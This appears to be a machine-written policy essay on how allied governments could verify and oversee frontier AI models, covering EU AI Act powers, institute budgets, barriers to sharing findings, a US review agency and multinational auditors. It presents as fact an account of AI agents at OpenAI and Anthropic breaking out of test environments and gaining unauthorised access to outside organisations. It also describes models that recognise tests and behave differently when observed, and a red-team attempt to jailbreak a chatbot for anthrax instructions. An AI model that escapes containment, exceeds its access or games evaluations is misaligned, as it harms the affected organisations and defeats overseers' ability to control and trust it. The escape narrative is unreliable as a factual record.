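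Six allied states in Western Europe set up their own nuclear inspectorate under the Euratom treaty of 1957, well before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This gave them trained inspectors and years of practice. But when negotiations on the wider treaty began, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom was a group of allies inspecting itself, and the dispute delayed the talks for years. The International Atomic Energy Agency eventually agreed to work alongside the European inspectors and check their findings independently.

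That experience suggests how allies could start without China and not waste the effort. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that states with AI institutes build verification capacity together. The institutes have engineers and some practice in comparing results, and they could test sensors, re-running and chip counts in one another's data centres long before any treaty. For China to accept the results eventually, its engineers will need to be able to take the instruments apart. Equipment that relies on a secret American chip, or on intelligence that Five Eyes members can't release, might work very well among allies but be useless for verification with China. The allies could avoid this by publishing their designs from the start and inviting Chinese researchers to try to break them.

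## What still stops allies from checking one another's AI

Allies could start testing chip counts and power sensors in one another's data centres at any time. In December 2026 they still struggled with the more basic task of finding out what an ally's company had built before it went on sale. The institutes that see unreleased models have little legal power over them, and the European Commission, which has the most power, tends to learn about them late.

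### What each government can compel

The EU's powers over general-purpose models, which include frontier models, took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order changes or take the model off the European market. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion.

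The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to the full access that the company's own employees have. It can make the company switch off its logs so that the company can't see what the testers are trying. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the developer appears to have broken the law.

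The other governments in this comparison have much weaker powers over developers, or different ones.

| Government | What it can compel | What depends on the company's consent |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Documents, access to a model, changes, withdrawal from the EU market | Probably access to models that never reach the EU market |
| US | A licence before foreigners use a model, on a contested legal basis | Testing before release |
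| UK | No power specific to frontier models | Testing before release |
| Canada | No power specific to frontier models; a proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 | Testing before release |
| Japan | Little; a 2025 law expects companies to cooperate but sets no penalties | Testing before release |
| Australia | No power specific to frontier models; the government dropped plans for mandatory guardrails in December 2025 | Testing before release |

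General laws fill some of the gaps. Police can search an office with a warrant, and data protection regulators can demand records, but an institute could hardly use either power to find out whether a model can help someone make a virus.

Washington can try to switch a model off for foreigners, as it did on 12 June, but it relies on the developer's goodwill to look inside one. President Trump's order of 2 June asked developers for voluntary early access and expressly disclaimed any power to require licences or advance approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation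 and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Biden used a Cold War industrial law, the Defense Production Act, to require developers to report their safety tests, and a later president could presumably use it again.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first real test of the European powers came from the summer's accidents, in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, was one of OpenAI's victims. Anthropic's model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

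Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run models in environments that the models can't break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. Formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies.

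It is unclear whether the law covers these accidents. The AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 kept this condition. The Act also exempts research, and both accidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the accidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

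This reading has some merit. Both companies sell models in Europe, and a duty to assess a model's dangers would do little good if it began only on the day of release. Lawyers had warned before the accidents that the exemptions are narrower than they look, and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues the same for researchers in general. But if a model never goes on sale in Europe, the lawyers who doubt the Commission's reach seem to have the stronger argument. The Commission's case would be stronger if an escaped agent ran on a model that Europeans could already buy.

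This matters to allies because much of the danger now arises inside AI companies, before they have a product for sale. If the exemption covers the accidents, the coalition's strongest law applies only after the riskiest stage.

The procedure is also slow. Christoph compares it with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against large platforms within months but fined nobody in the first year. It opened its case against X in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. On that timetable, a decision about the summer's agents would arrive in late 2028, when nobody would be using the models involved. So far the Commission has only the companies' own account of what happened, which verification is supposed to improve on.

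### The institutes' budgets, staff and access

The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Many of its staff came from OpenAI and Google. When a reporter visited in May, four staff members were trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax, and used a custom algorithm when the chatbot refused, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

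The American institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), though other estimates run to $15 million. It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head. The Commerce Department hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings, though others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more money.

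The institute has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. This may be the most harmful change for allies. Engineers in Tokyo can read a published evaluation, like the one of DeepSeek's models in 2025, on the same day as engineers in Washington, without needing clearance or an agreement.

Yet this small office has some of the best access in the world. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, it has roughly 30 staff, has done more than 40 evaluations, and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. The British institute also tests models before release, but missed Mythos 5.1 in September.

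The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. Canada and Australia started smaller: Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years when it opened in 2024, and Australia set aside about A$30 million for its own in late 2025.

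A tester's budget affects its results as well as the number of tests it can run. In July the British institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking abilities, and that readers should always consider how much computing a test used (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). Ten attempts at its simulated company network can use up to a billion tokens. If a million tokens cost $10, testing one model this way would cost up to $10,000. A hundred such tests, each under ten settings, would cost up to $10 million, the American institute's entire allocation for the year. Developers can let testers use a model free of charge, but then testers depend on the company for their budget as well as their access.

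### Why findings don't travel

Even a well-funded institute with access to a model may be unable to tell its allies what it found, because some results are secret from the start. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published when Britain founded the institute, explained that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, an evaluator judging whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work has to know what would work. In the United States, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA run the classified benchmarking process behind the threshold for early access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A finding from that process becomes subject to the third-party rule as soon as a partner receives it.

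An institute could avoid some of this by writing two reports from the start, a detailed one and a short one that lists only the model version tested, the kind of danger found and its severity. The short report would give an ally enough to ask the company for access. Someone would still have to approve sharing it, but there would be less in it to dispute.

**Company secrets.** The EU can demand more from a developer than anyone else can, but it is limited in what it can pass on. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code. They may share confidential information with regulators in other countries only under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The EU could sign such agreements with Britain, Canada and Japan without waiting for a wider coalition. But the article refers to "regulatory authorities", and the British and Japanese institutes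 are not regulators. The agreements would have to address this, perhaps by sending the material through a regulator.

**Institutes use different testing methods.** Three institutes once gave the same model three different reading scores. The Network's guidance should reduce such differences, but until it does, a government that receives only a score from an ally will not know exactly what the score means.

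**Models that recognise a test.** Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it was probably being tested. A few agents in the Network's third exercise seemed to suspect the same. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 10 per cent of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. An institute whose tests fool the model nine times out of ten would measure 9 per cent, while one whose tests fool it one time in ten would measure 1 per cent. Both would have counted correctly, and agreeing on token limits or prompts would not remove the difference.

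Sharing tests can make this worse, because a widely circulated test is more likely to end up in the next model's training data. A better approach is to look inside the model. Anthropic's researchers have weakened the internal signals that go with a model's suspicion that it is being tested, then checked whether it behaved worse. To repeat this, an outsider needs to be able to change the model while it runs. The EU regulation provides for this kind of access, but the other institutes would have to ask for it as a favour.

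### A dangerous finding in an unreleased model

Suppose an American company gives the US institute a new model 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners. On the sixth day the testers find that the model can take over a controller used in power stations. A German firm makes the controller, and utilities in Britain, Canada and Japan use it.

The German manufacturer could learn of the specific flaws in the controller within days, because cyber agencies report flaws to manufacturers all the time and needn't explain how they found them. The manufacturer would fix those flaws. But the German engineers would have no reason to suspect the more important part of the finding, which is that a model exists that can find more flaws in this controller and in others.

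The US institute couldn't announce that on its own. The company's contract would probably give it a say over the release of its secrets, and the intelligence agencies would probably have a say too if the testers had used the classified benchmarks. The White House might well want to be consulted as well.

Britain is the ally most likely to hear about an American test result. The NSA could send a report to GCHQ, unless someone marked it NOFORN. The US institute could tell its British counterpart under their 2024 memorandum, as far as law and contracts allowed. The company could also give the British institute the model, which would let the institute repeat the test and check the American result. Britain's cyber agency could then warn the utilities, but no British authority could stop the model's release.

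Canada, Australia and New Zealand might get the same intelligence report, even though New Zealand isn't in the Network. All three could warn their utilities but could not easily check the finding. Canada has a new partnership with Britain for sensitive reports, but Britain would need American consent to use it for this report.

Japan belongs to the Network, which has no confidential channel, but not to the Five Eyes, which have one. Japan would depend on the United States deciding to release a version to Tokyo. Japan could then ask the company for the model, but the company could refuse.

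The AI Office is the most likely to be left out. Its American counterpart is supposed to shield American companies from foreign rules, and including the office would give a regulator grounds to act. The office might know that the model exists, because developers must notify it of very large models they intend to sell in Europe. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also promise a safety report by the time a model goes on sale, so the office would probably learn of the danger from the company around the time of release.

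At that point the EU could do more than any other ally, including keeping the model off the European market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) says that the EU can demand an evaluation before a model is released in the region, though a company that had not yet decided to sell there could contest this. Even a ban would give limited protection, because a criminal with an American account could still use the model to attack a power station in Bavaria.

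The 30 days are another difficulty. If allied institutes count as "other trusted partners", a company that strictly follows the American framework would make them wait until the US government had finished, and they might get the model on the same day as a bank. It is also unclear whether they would qualify, since, as a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists has pointed out, there are no established criteria for trusted partners.

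If Washington decided to stop the release, the available tool would be another export control letter. That would keep the model from foreign criminals with American accounts, but also from the British testers who might confirm the danger. If Washington decided to say nothing, its allies could not tell whether a test had found a problem.

### A US review agency that allies could rely on

Rasser proposes to replace these improvised arrangements with an agency set up by Congress, with the existing institute as its technical core. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, have a third party validate the result, and publish written findings. A report of an acute danger would trigger a 72-hour emergency review, after which the agency could order temporary measures. It would have to justify them in writing within 30 days or let them lapse, and the company could challenge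 them in court.

The measures would fit the problem. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and some monitoring, while a model with a serious ability and weak safeguards might be restricted to approved users. Under such a system, officials would have had several options in June between doing nothing and shutting off two models worldwide.

Allies would take part through mutual recognition, under which one state accepts another's test instead of repeating it. A model that passed in the United States would not have to be tested again in Canada and Japan. Rasser proposes building on the Network and adding India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Members would first recognise one another's security evaluations, then agree on common test standards, and much later align their export controls.

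In June the House science committee approved a bill to establish the American institute in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Estimates of what a properly equipped institute needs range from $84 million to $100 million a year, eight to ten times its current allocation.

American critics expect such an agency to be slow, or to end up serving the industry or the president. The free-market James Madison Institute objected in May that a review then under discussion at the White House looked similar to the Biden rule that Trump had abolished, and arguably more intrusive. Rasser fairly answers the concern about industry or presidential control by pointing out that the June order came from one company's private report about a competitor, with no independent check or public record. Fixed terms for the agency's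 leaders and funding from Congress instead of fees would at least improve on that.

A different worry, and a harder one to answer, is that mutual recognition means relying on someone else's work, which is safe only for a government that could do the work itself. Europe's aviation regulator, for example, had largely accepted the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, it grounded the aircraft a day before the Americans did, insisted on its own review, and let the aircraft fly again two months after they had. It could do this because it had engineers, a legal right to Boeing's data and the power to ground planes. Of the allies discussed here, only the EU has similar legal powers over AI models, and only Britain has testers comparable to those engineers.

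Rasser's order of steps also looks wrong. If members recognise one another's evaluations before they agree on standards, Japan could have to accept a pass from an institute that tested the model with no examples and a small token budget. Agreeing on a few standards first would be safer, starting with cyber tests, where the institutes have the most practice. Each member should also keep the right to retest. With those changes the proposal would be worth having, because it would give allies written findings, which they mostly lack today. It would still depend on Washington publishing the findings, and on foreign officials trusting an agency whose leaders an American president would choose.

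### Testing as one team

A second remedy is for people from several governments to work together instead of sending findings to one another. Zelikow and his co-authors, writing for the Hoover Institution (2024), wanted their allied threat assessments designed for coalition intelligence rather than for American security alone. British, Canadian and Japanese testers with clearances might join an American team and work on the same model under one contract with its developer. In the power station case, a Japanese engineer would then have known on the sixth day.

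The EU already has a multinational group of a kind, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts whom the Commission can appoint to evaluate models. Its members include Americans, Britons, Canadians and a Chinese national. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. But members serve in a personal capacity and have signed confidentiality declarations, so a British member can't report to the British government. The Commission must also consider whether an expert it appoints has had a contract with the developer in the past year, which may count against some of the people who know frontier models best.

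An allied team would raise the same question of loyalty. If the Japanese engineer may not report to Tokyo, Japan has lent out a scarce specialist and learned nothing, but if reporting is allowed, the company and the NSA will be slower to show the team anything sensitive. The Five Eyes manage this with integrees, staff from one member who work under another's command, but they have had decades of practice and few commercial secrets are at stake.

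But the bigger weakness is that the team would depend on its host's permission. A new export order could remove its foreign members overnight, and the host could also expel them after a quarrel about something else, much as Ukraine lost access to American intelligence in March 2025. A joint team is therefore useful for sharing warnings while relations are good, but it is a poor way to check on the host. Rotating the testing of American models between Maryland and London, with some of the computing under British control, would help a little, because no single government could then end the work without the others noticing.

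### Auditors who report to more than one government

The third approach has outsiders check promises that companies have already made, such as those in the September accord and the Paris declaration. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. The large advantage for allies is that an auditor's report is not intelligence, so no third-party rule applies to it. A contract could require the auditor to send the report to London, Brussels and Tokyo on the same day as Washington.

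The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, would create auditors of this sort. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026) explains that the government would license private firms to verify developers' safety claims. A firm that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model even during development. The bill gives nobody the job of deciding whether each model should be released. As Sexton describes it, the bill also has no role for allies, though Congress could add one by letting the auditors report to approved foreign institutes.

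Developers would pay the auditors, so a firm that fails a client's model may lose one of only a handful of clients. Sexton warns that badly designed auditors could become rubber stamps. Private firms would also find it harder than an institute to use classified information, so they might miss the dangers that governments care most about.

Some evidence suggests that the payment problem can be solved. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. The auditors also knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Allied governments could copy this by collecting a levy from developers and choosing the auditors themselves. With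 only four or five frontier developers and few qualified firms, random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat, but the fixed fee and repeat checks should still work.

An audited promise also needs a consequence if the company breaks it, and the EU can supply one. Under the AI Act, a company under scrutiny for a systemic risk can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them legally binding. The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic could end with commitments about how each company isolates its test environments and who may inspect them. Both the companies and the Commission might prefer that to a long dispute over the research exemption, which the Commission could lose.
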